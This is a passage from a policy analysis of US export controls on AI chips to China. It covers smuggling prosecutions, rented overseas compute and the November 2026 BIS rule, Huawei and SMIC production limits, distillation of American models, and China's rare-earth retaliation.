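| October 2026 | The owner of Earthmade Computer in California | More than $300 million of servers sent through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork |
| December 2026 | The head of a Chinese electronics company that worked with Megaspeed | Servers with Nvidia chips diverted to China |

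The Houston and Earthmade cases together cover about $460 million, equal to six weeks of smuggling at the rate reported for mid-2025. Investigators usually reconstructed the shipments from payment and transport records months or years later, when the chips had long been in use. The law makes enforcement harder. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know, or have good reason to suspect, that it will divert them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, is also small. The administration requested $450 million for it for 2027, less than half the value of the chips reportedly smuggled in three months of mid-2025.

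American policy has not always helped the prosecutors either. The Justice Department announced the Houston case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

The largest disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* relayed a report that 240,000 barred chips had reached China with the help of Megaspeed's former chief executive. Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company says that American officials, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has called the claims debunked. But Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump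 Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, reported that the Commerce and Justice departments had been investigating since 2024, that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025, into suspected false declarations in server purchases. No court has ruled on whether Megaspeed diverted chips, so estimates that include the 240,000 are uncertain.

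Smuggled chips go to universities as well as AI companies. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, found universities on American blacklists among the buyers.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips outside China by renting them in a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia, sending the data there, running the training remotely and bringing home the finished model. The older export controls did not apply because the chips never entered China. The Wall Street Journal described two such arrangements in 2025. In one, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data. In the other, a Shanghai company got access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre.

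American officials had known for years that Chinese companies could get denied computing power through third countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips those countries could import, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Officials took a new interest in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security was mapping how Chinese companies rented the chips they could not buy.

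Renting computing power abroad is a cheaper way around the controls than smuggling chips. The customer gets working machines in a proper data centre, with the manufacturer's support, and the data centre's owner can sign contracts and borrow from banks. Renting is also much easier to shut down, because the owner needs more American chips and does not want to lose access to them.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

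The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. According to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule puts two main restrictions on chips outside China. Beijing called the rule economic coercion.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore still supply its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while exports to a Malaysian competitor need one.

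The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia. The rule classifies a company by where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm is treated as Chinese. Licence applications are reviewed case by case.

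The rule regulates the movement of chips and uses the identity of a data centre's customers to decide whether the chips may move, although news summaries often describe it as treating remote access as an export. The bureau has less leverage over chips already installed. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year but mild for one that has bought all it wants. The bureau also suggests that some earlier arrangements may already have been unlawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats that position as contestable.

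A "significant" amount of computing power means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is how many trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The table applies this to four Nvidia chips.

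| Chip | Score per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 and H200 (2022 and 2024) | 15,824 | about 760 |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | about 330 |

This limit is low for a company at the frontier, which may use tens of thousands of chips at once. The Indonesian arrangement would exceed it about sevenfold. The limit still allows useful work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which surprised American observers at the end of 2024, on 2,048 chips with the same score as the H100. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. With 760 chips, the same run would take about five months instead of two. The limit will also tighten by itself as chips improve, like the fixed performance ceiling in the 2022 controls.

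Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked so closely that they work as one. Deciding which sites count as linked will take some judgement, and the firm advises companies to consider sending the bureau comments on it. An exemption for commercial recommendation systems, which pick products or videos for users of shopping sites and social media, also creates difficulty because the same chips can run a recommendation system or train a language model. Checking what a customer does with the chips is the hardest part of verification. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a customer's declared use with its known business as a weak method, and auditing the capacity a cloud company supplies as only moderately effective.

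The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. Foundries must presume that such a chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the bureau has removed some of the ways to show this. Before 2025, Huawei got parts for its AI chips through another Chinese designer, which ordered them from TSMC without TSMC knowing they were for Huawei. The rule closes part of that route.

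Companies reacted before any licence decision. Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for such projects. By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The landlords behaved as Early's profit-seekers should. They had no political stake in Chinese AI and pulled back as soon as the business threatened their supply of chips.

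The rule remained in force as issued in early December. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the bureau may change the threshold or the list of countries afterwards. Some gaps remain. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips, and point out that Chinese companies could legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access, so that it need not rely on controlling hardware shipments.

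### What rerouting costs the target

A higher price hurts an AI company much more than a missile factory. Suppose a $1 million missile contains $10,000 of foreign electronics. If smugglers double the price of the electronics, the missile costs 1 per cent more, which a government at war will readily pay. But accelerators make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Chinese dealers were selling servers with eight B200 chips for up to $489,000, about 50 per cent above the American price. At that premium, a company with a fixed server budget can buy a third fewer servers.

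Delay matters more to Russia than higher prices do. A missile factory can pay double for a chip, but one late part can hold up the whole weapon. Russia has responded by stockpiling, which ties up money and works only for parts it knows it will need. For a Chinese AI company, a few months' delay means training the next model on older chips than its American competitors use. The company can partly make up for this by using more of the older chips, which takes more electricity.

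Buyers on the grey market also cannot complain about faulty goods. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing an industry source, reported in October 2022 that the share of faulty chips in shipments from China had risen from 2 per cent to 40 per cent. Russian buyers were still adjusting then and have probably found better suppliers since. Nvidia refuses to service diverted accelerators, and large clusters break down often. Buyers can instead pay repair firms in Shenzhen, one of which told Reuters in 2025 that it fixed up to 500 Nvidia chips a month.

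The most lasting harm to Russia is its dependence on China. Before the war, Russia could buy chips from competing sellers in Europe, America and Asia. Now almost all of them come from or through China, which can raise prices, slow payments or tighten its export rules whenever it could gain something from Washington. China has already limited exports of some drone parts, and both Russian and Ukrainian manufacturers had to look for ways around the limits. Moscow has little to offer in return except oil, gas and political support, which Beijing can already get on good terms.

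Chinese AI companies rented computing power abroad from data centre operators that depended on Nvidia, so a single American rule could interrupt much of it within weeks. Smuggled chips cost more and have no manufacturer support if they break down, but the United States cannot easily take them back once they are in China. The November rule therefore gives Chinese companies a reason to move their most important work to China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects them to train models there and use foreign data centres mainly to serve customers. How well that works depends on how many chips they can get in China.

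## Can China make its own chips, or do without them?

China makes older chips in very large numbers but produces little AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese AI models are nevertheless only a few months behind the best American ones. Their developers have made up for much of the shortfall in computing power by using foreign chips, more efficient methods and training data taken from American models.

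### Lithography and the foundries

China is furthest behind in lithography. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, so Chinese foundries make their best chips with deep ultraviolet light, which has a much longer wavelength. A single exposure at that wavelength cannot print the finest patterns, so foundries split each pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another, a method called multipatterning. Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so output falls and defects rise.

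Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine that could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip. Epoch AI does not expect usable Chinese machines until after 2030. Until then SMIC, China's leading foundry, would be limited to roughly the 5-nanometre class.

N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the chip was still much less efficient than its foreign rivals. TSMC is advancing too, and Epoch AI expects it to keep its twofold lead in density through 2030.

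SMIC ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly tripled its profit to $479 million (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). It is the only Chinese foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li 2026) argues that this capacity now limits Chinese AI chips more than design skill does. China does much better with older chips. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao 2026) finds that Chinese foundries can fill their factories, raise prices and make money, mostly by selling to Chinese customers.

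Outsiders have to guess at SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work. Huawei's designs offer a clue. Its main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of processor silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC had reportedly made many of them. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400. A simple model shows why a designer would shrink them. If defects fall at random with density *D*, a die of area *A* escapes them all with probability

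*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

At a hypothetical density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 per cent of the large dies would work, compared with 45 per cent of the small ones. A wafer cut into small dies would therefore give 1.7 times as much usable silicon. Designers can also switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest, so actual yields are higher than this model predicts.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else in 2026. Before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce its own high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese versions are about two generations behind the best.

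Huawei has partly designed around the shortage. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer piece by piece, reading from memory for each one. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, for processing prompts and gives it cheaper, slower memory. It saves high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output as follows.

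| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of these 1.5 million chips would contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. The share should rise quickly because CXMT is expanding. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis projections in which CXMT's wafers for this memory rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

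### Huawei's accelerators and their software

Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about half as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as Nvidia's H100 of 2022. On the 4-bit numbers that newer systems increasingly use, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend. If the Ascend costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar but about the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei is therefore more competitive at generating answers than at training models, because generating answers depends more on memory speed.

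Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. It plans to ship a system of 8,192 Ascends at the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. Any two chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's system share links that may become congested, so programmers have to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

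In September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next high-end chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. But Nvidia is also improving its chips, and in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) took the faster schedule into account and still expected Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

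Software widens the gap in practice. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools refined over almost two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese companies running strong open models on chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon, and beginning to train some models on Chinese chips. As they do more of this, Huawei's engineers can find and fix more faults.

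### How much computing power does China make?

Epoch AI compares total output by converting every chip into the number of H100s with the same processing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million. At the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its output is 6 per cent of Nvidia's. The projections below all depend heavily on memory.

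| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100s | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled memory | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Analysts agree more about the quality of Huawei's chips than about their number. In 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI's figures are similar. Production forecasts have changed much more. In September 2025 RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. At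 two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips, about half of what Epoch AI now expects. The 950PR, which avoids the memory shortage, probably explains much of the difference.

Huawei is also only part of the Chinese industry. The market research firm IDC gives Nvidia 34 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Huawei 28 per cent, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Other Chinese firms therefore have at most 38 per cent. If these are shares of units, and the other firms' chips are as good as Huawei's, total Chinese output is about 9 per cent of Nvidia's. This estimate is generous to China, and it leaves out the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for their own use.

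Other reports on market share disagree. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) is consistent with IDC's figures. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu has said Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei concedes that figures for Nvidia are hard to collect. Some counts may use revenue and others units, and smuggled chips are difficult to include in either. By either measure, Huawei's share can rise simply because Nvidia sells less.

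### The foreign chips that Beijing turned away

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules, with much less processing power than the H100. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, which stopped sales. The administration reversed course in July, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

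Chinese regulators responded by questioning Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraging companies from buying it. By September the internet regulator had told large technology firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*.

In December 2025 President Trump then agreed to let Nvidia sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the change would cut the gap between the best Nvidia chip and the best one China could buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. But by June 2026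 sales had stalled because Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese chips, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

Beijing gave up a lot of computing power. An Nvidia H200 performs about as many operations as two Huawei Ascend 950DTs, so one million H200s would have supplied more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. An order that size is plausible because Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China in 2024, though they were weaker models, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 that year.

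Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling to China preserves American influence and that a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the machines to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports both positions. Unlike a ban, Huang's policy needs Beijing's cooperation, because China can refuse to become dependent on American chips. Beijing had good reason to refuse, since Washington had just cut off the H20 and restored it within three months, and Lutnick had openly described dependence as the goal.

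The policy hurts China's AI companies, which still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad reduced the harm, at least until the American rule of November 2026. Beijing chose to have less computing power now to guarantee customers for Huawei and SMIC, though it may also have hoped that refusing the H200 would win it something better.

### More efficient training and open models

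Chinese developers have also reduced the number of chips they need. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word it processes. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which lets the same chip perform more operations per second.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs that the controls encouraged such work. They found that Chinese researchers shifted more of their attention to saving computing power after October 2022, for example by compressing models. They also counted how often developers copied software projects related to language models to build on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese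 developers and by 0.012 among American ones. This is weak evidence of a causal effect, because copying a project takes almost no effort and Chinese interest in language models was growing anyway. Jin and colleagues describe it only as an association.

Efficiency helps China reach a given level of performance more than it helps China catch up. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them too. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a task, a company with 25 times as many chips as a rival can still do 25 times as much.

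Releasing a model openly, so that anyone can download and run it, also saves the developer computing power, because users can run the model on their own machines instead of the developer's. Outside China, those machines can legally contain Nvidia's best chips. Others also improve the model at their own expense. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially among small models. But the developer earns less from each user, and openness does little to reduce the computing power it needs to serve the many people in China who use its apps.

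### Learning from American models

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and often its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can replace much costly trial and error. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek compared two ways of teaching mathematics to a mid-sized model. The model scored 47 per cent on a competition test after practising with automatic scoring, and 73 per cent after training on R1's answers. DeepSeek was distilling its own model in that experiment, but the method also works with other developers' models.

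Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

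Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States, according to the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article quotes an unnamed American official as saying Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Their view seems more likely, since a company still needs a capable base model and plenty of computing power to make good use of another model's answers. Distillation also requires someone else to have built a better model first, so it is much more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

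Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. In October Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap is larger.

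Chinese chips are years behind, but Chinese models can be months behind because they do not depend on Chinese chips alone. A three-month gap between the best models is also a poor measure of how many people or automated agents each country can serve, which depends more directly on how many chips it has.

### Did the controls create the push for self-sufficiency?

Huang says that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls drove it out. Eric Xu told a Huawei conference in 2025 that the controls had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Both men have a commercial interest in what they say, but Nvidia's share did collapse. Hugging Face also notes that Chinese chip development sped up as the controls tightened.

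China was trying to make its own chips before the controls, though. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and a year later its Made in China 2025 programme set high targets for domestic production. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, a year before Washington put the company on the Entity List. In July 2022, three months before the October controls, the research firm TechInsights identified a 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip inside a bitcoin-mining machine. American restrictions could still have influenced SMIC's work, since the company had been on the Entity List since December 2020.

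Both sides are partly right because the controls have two effects. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends Chinese buyers to Huawei, which years of subsidies failed to do while Nvidia's chips were freely available. But restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can supply them. The second effect looks stronger at present. SMIC's factories are nearly full and fifteen designers are competing for its best process, so more customers cannot raise its output much until it expands. Profit from the extra demand will help pay for that expansion, and experience with Ascend will improve Huawei's software, so the first effect could outweigh the second in the 2030s.

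A better test would compare restricted and unrestricted types of chips that received similar Chinese subsidies. If Chinese production grew much faster for the restricted types, the controls probably caused the difference. Internal orders from Chinese foundries would also help show which factory lines they had planned before October 2022.

The most useful test would be to let Chinese companies buy H200s freely and see whether they returned to Nvidia. If they did, Huawei's current market share would owe more to restrictions than to the quality of its chips. If they stayed with Huawei's Ascend chips, the controls would have helped create a lasting competitor. Beijing has so far prevented this test by steering buyers. It did so while Washington was offering to sell, so American controls alone can no longer explain Nvidia's low share in 2026.

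Industry observers quoted in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), also in the Global Times, say China will continue replacing foreign chips whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If so, lifting the controls would not restore Nvidia's old position. China would use imported chips to fill the gap while its own industry caught up.

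## How has China retaliated, and what did it gain?

China has retaliated mainly by restricting exports of minerals that foreign factories cannot easily buy elsewhere. In 2025 this pressure led Washington to restore sales of chip-design software and suspend a major new export control, and China let more minerals out. But US controls on the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines stayed in place. When the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad in November 2026, Beijing threatened countermeasures but had announced none by early December.

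### From a complaint to a ban

For months after October 2022, China did little except protest and file a complaint at the World Trade Organization. It had no advanced chips to withhold from American buyers, and punishing American chip firms in general would have hurt the Chinese factories that relied on them. But it could punish Micron with little harm to itself, because Chinese buyers could get similar memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. Micron estimated that this put a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk.

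On 3 July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rules on lithography machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. Gallium is used in radar and power chips, and germanium is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, the first month of licensing. Shipments then slowly resumed.

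| Date | What came before | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | US chip controls of October | Complaint at the World Trade Organization |
| May 2023 | The same controls, and allied talks on joining them | Critical infrastructure operators must stop buying from Micron |
| July 2023 | Dutch rules on lithography machines | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Tighter US chip rules | Licences for graphite, three days later |
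| December 2024 | US controls on memory and 140 more organisations | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, one day later |
| April 2025 | US tariffs on most countries | Licences for seven rare earths, two days later |
| October 2025 | US affiliates rule | Rare-earth rules that reach foreign-made goods, ten days later |
| August 2026 | US telecoms restrictions and a forced-labour blacklist | Controls on drone parts and several smaller measures |
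| November 2026 | US rule on rented chips | A warning |

China's December 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States leaked through third countries, much as American bans do. Reuters found that American buyers imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the five months to April 2025, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony. Even a complete ban would have done little damage to the American economy as a whole. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cut American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent. To do more damage, China needed to restrict a mineral that factories could not run without, which it did in April 2025.

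### How a licence can stop a factory

Rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. Most of the ore comes from Chinese mines, and Chinese plants do over nine-tenths of the refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium. A small amount of either helps a magnet keep its strength when the motor around it gets hot, so makers of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need them. The licences also cover finished magnets that contain these metals.

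A foreign company that wants such magnets asks its Chinese supplier to apply to the Ministry of Commerce. The application names the final user and explains what the magnets are for, and officials can ask for more detail. They have 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide, so they can stop a factory's production without refusing an application. If a maker of car parts has five weeks of magnets in stock and approval takes the full nine weeks, its factory may stand idle for four weeks, plus the time the shipment takes to arrive.

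The first stoppages in 2025 came within that nine-week period. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making the Swift in Japan at the end of the month. In early June the association of European car-parts makers said that China had approved only about a quarter of its members' applications and that several production lines had shut down. China's magnet exports in May were 74 per cent lower than a year earlier.

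The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey. A factory that builds 1,000 cars a day at $45,000 each would lose more than that in sales if it shut down for four days.

Licences also suit bargaining better than a ban does. Beijing can speed up or slow down approvals without announcing a new policy, favour one country's buyers over another's, and learn from the applications which foreign firms depend on which materials. Foreign governments have trouble telling deliberate pressure from slow paperwork. Washington was still complaining a year after the truce, telling Vice Premier He Lifeng on 6 November 2026 that China must immediately deliver the rare earths it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

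### The two bargains of 2025

In May 2025 American and Chinese negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut tariffs that both sides had raised above 100 per cent. American officials believed China had also agreed to release rare earths. When shipments stayed low, the United States stopped sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. At talks in London in June, China promised to approve more export licences, and by early July the United States had lifted the software restrictions. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that allowing Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China again was part of the same deal on rare-earth magnets, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it.

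The second exchange began with the affiliates rule of 29 September, which covered subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced its broadest controls yet. It added five rare earths to its control list and also restricted industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift notes that the controls also applied to products made overseas with Chinese material. From December 2025 a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The United States has long claimed similar power over foreign chips through its foreign direct product rule.

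President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a truce instead.

| The United States agreed to | China agreed to |
|---|---|
| Suspend the affiliates rule for a year | Suspend the October rare-earth rules for a year |
| Suspend port fees on Chinese ships | Suspend port fees on American ships |
| Halve a 20 per cent tariff linked to the drug fentanyl | Buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year |

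In November China also suspended the 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but it kept the April licensing requirements. The White House said China would issue general licences for American users and called this a de facto removal of controls imposed since 2023, though Beijing never described the deal that way.

This episode is the best evidence so far that a state denied chips can bargain by retaliating. Pape would ask whether something else better explains the American retreat, and Trump certainly wanted soybean sales and calmer markets. But Washington had blocked the design software because of the rare-earth shortage and restored access once China promised more licences. It also openly traded its affiliates rule for China's October controls. In return for the truce, China agreed to buy soybeans and gave up some leverage, but it promised nothing about its chip industry or its armed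 forces.

Almost everything China won back, however, it had lost within the previous few months. The software restrictions had lasted about five weeks, the affiliates rule six weeks and the H20 restriction three months. The main controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in place. New measures are probably easier to trade away, because the companies losing sales have not yet adjusted and are still complaining. Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the more powerful H200 might be the exception, since it went well beyond restoring the earlier position. But Nvidia's lobbying and the US government's 25 per cent share of the proceeds could explain that decision just as well as China's leverage over minerals.

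China may also have prevented controls that nobody outside the US government ever saw. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Trump administration had frozen new export controls on China to protect the trade talks. The freeze could be worth more to Beijing than the suspension of existing measures, but its value can't be measured.

Restricting mineral exports encourages buyers to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. After China held back rare earths during a dispute in 2010, Japan took most of a decade to cut China's share of its supply from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. China can probably use the threat several more times before alternative supplies are large enough to weaken it.

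### Nexperia

Beijing also tried chip denial itself, withholding chips made by the Dutch company Nexperia. These are simple transistors and diodes, many of which cost a few cents and go into cars. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the American Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too.

On 30 September 2025, the day after the rule appeared, the Dutch economy minister took the power to block decisions at Nexperia. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Dutch officials denied acting for Washington. However, court papers showed that American officials had told them in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to remove its chief executive to get an exemption from the Entity List.

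On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but packaged about 70 per cent of its chips in China, so the ban cut off customers within weeks. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico at the end of October and reduced output in the United States and Canada.

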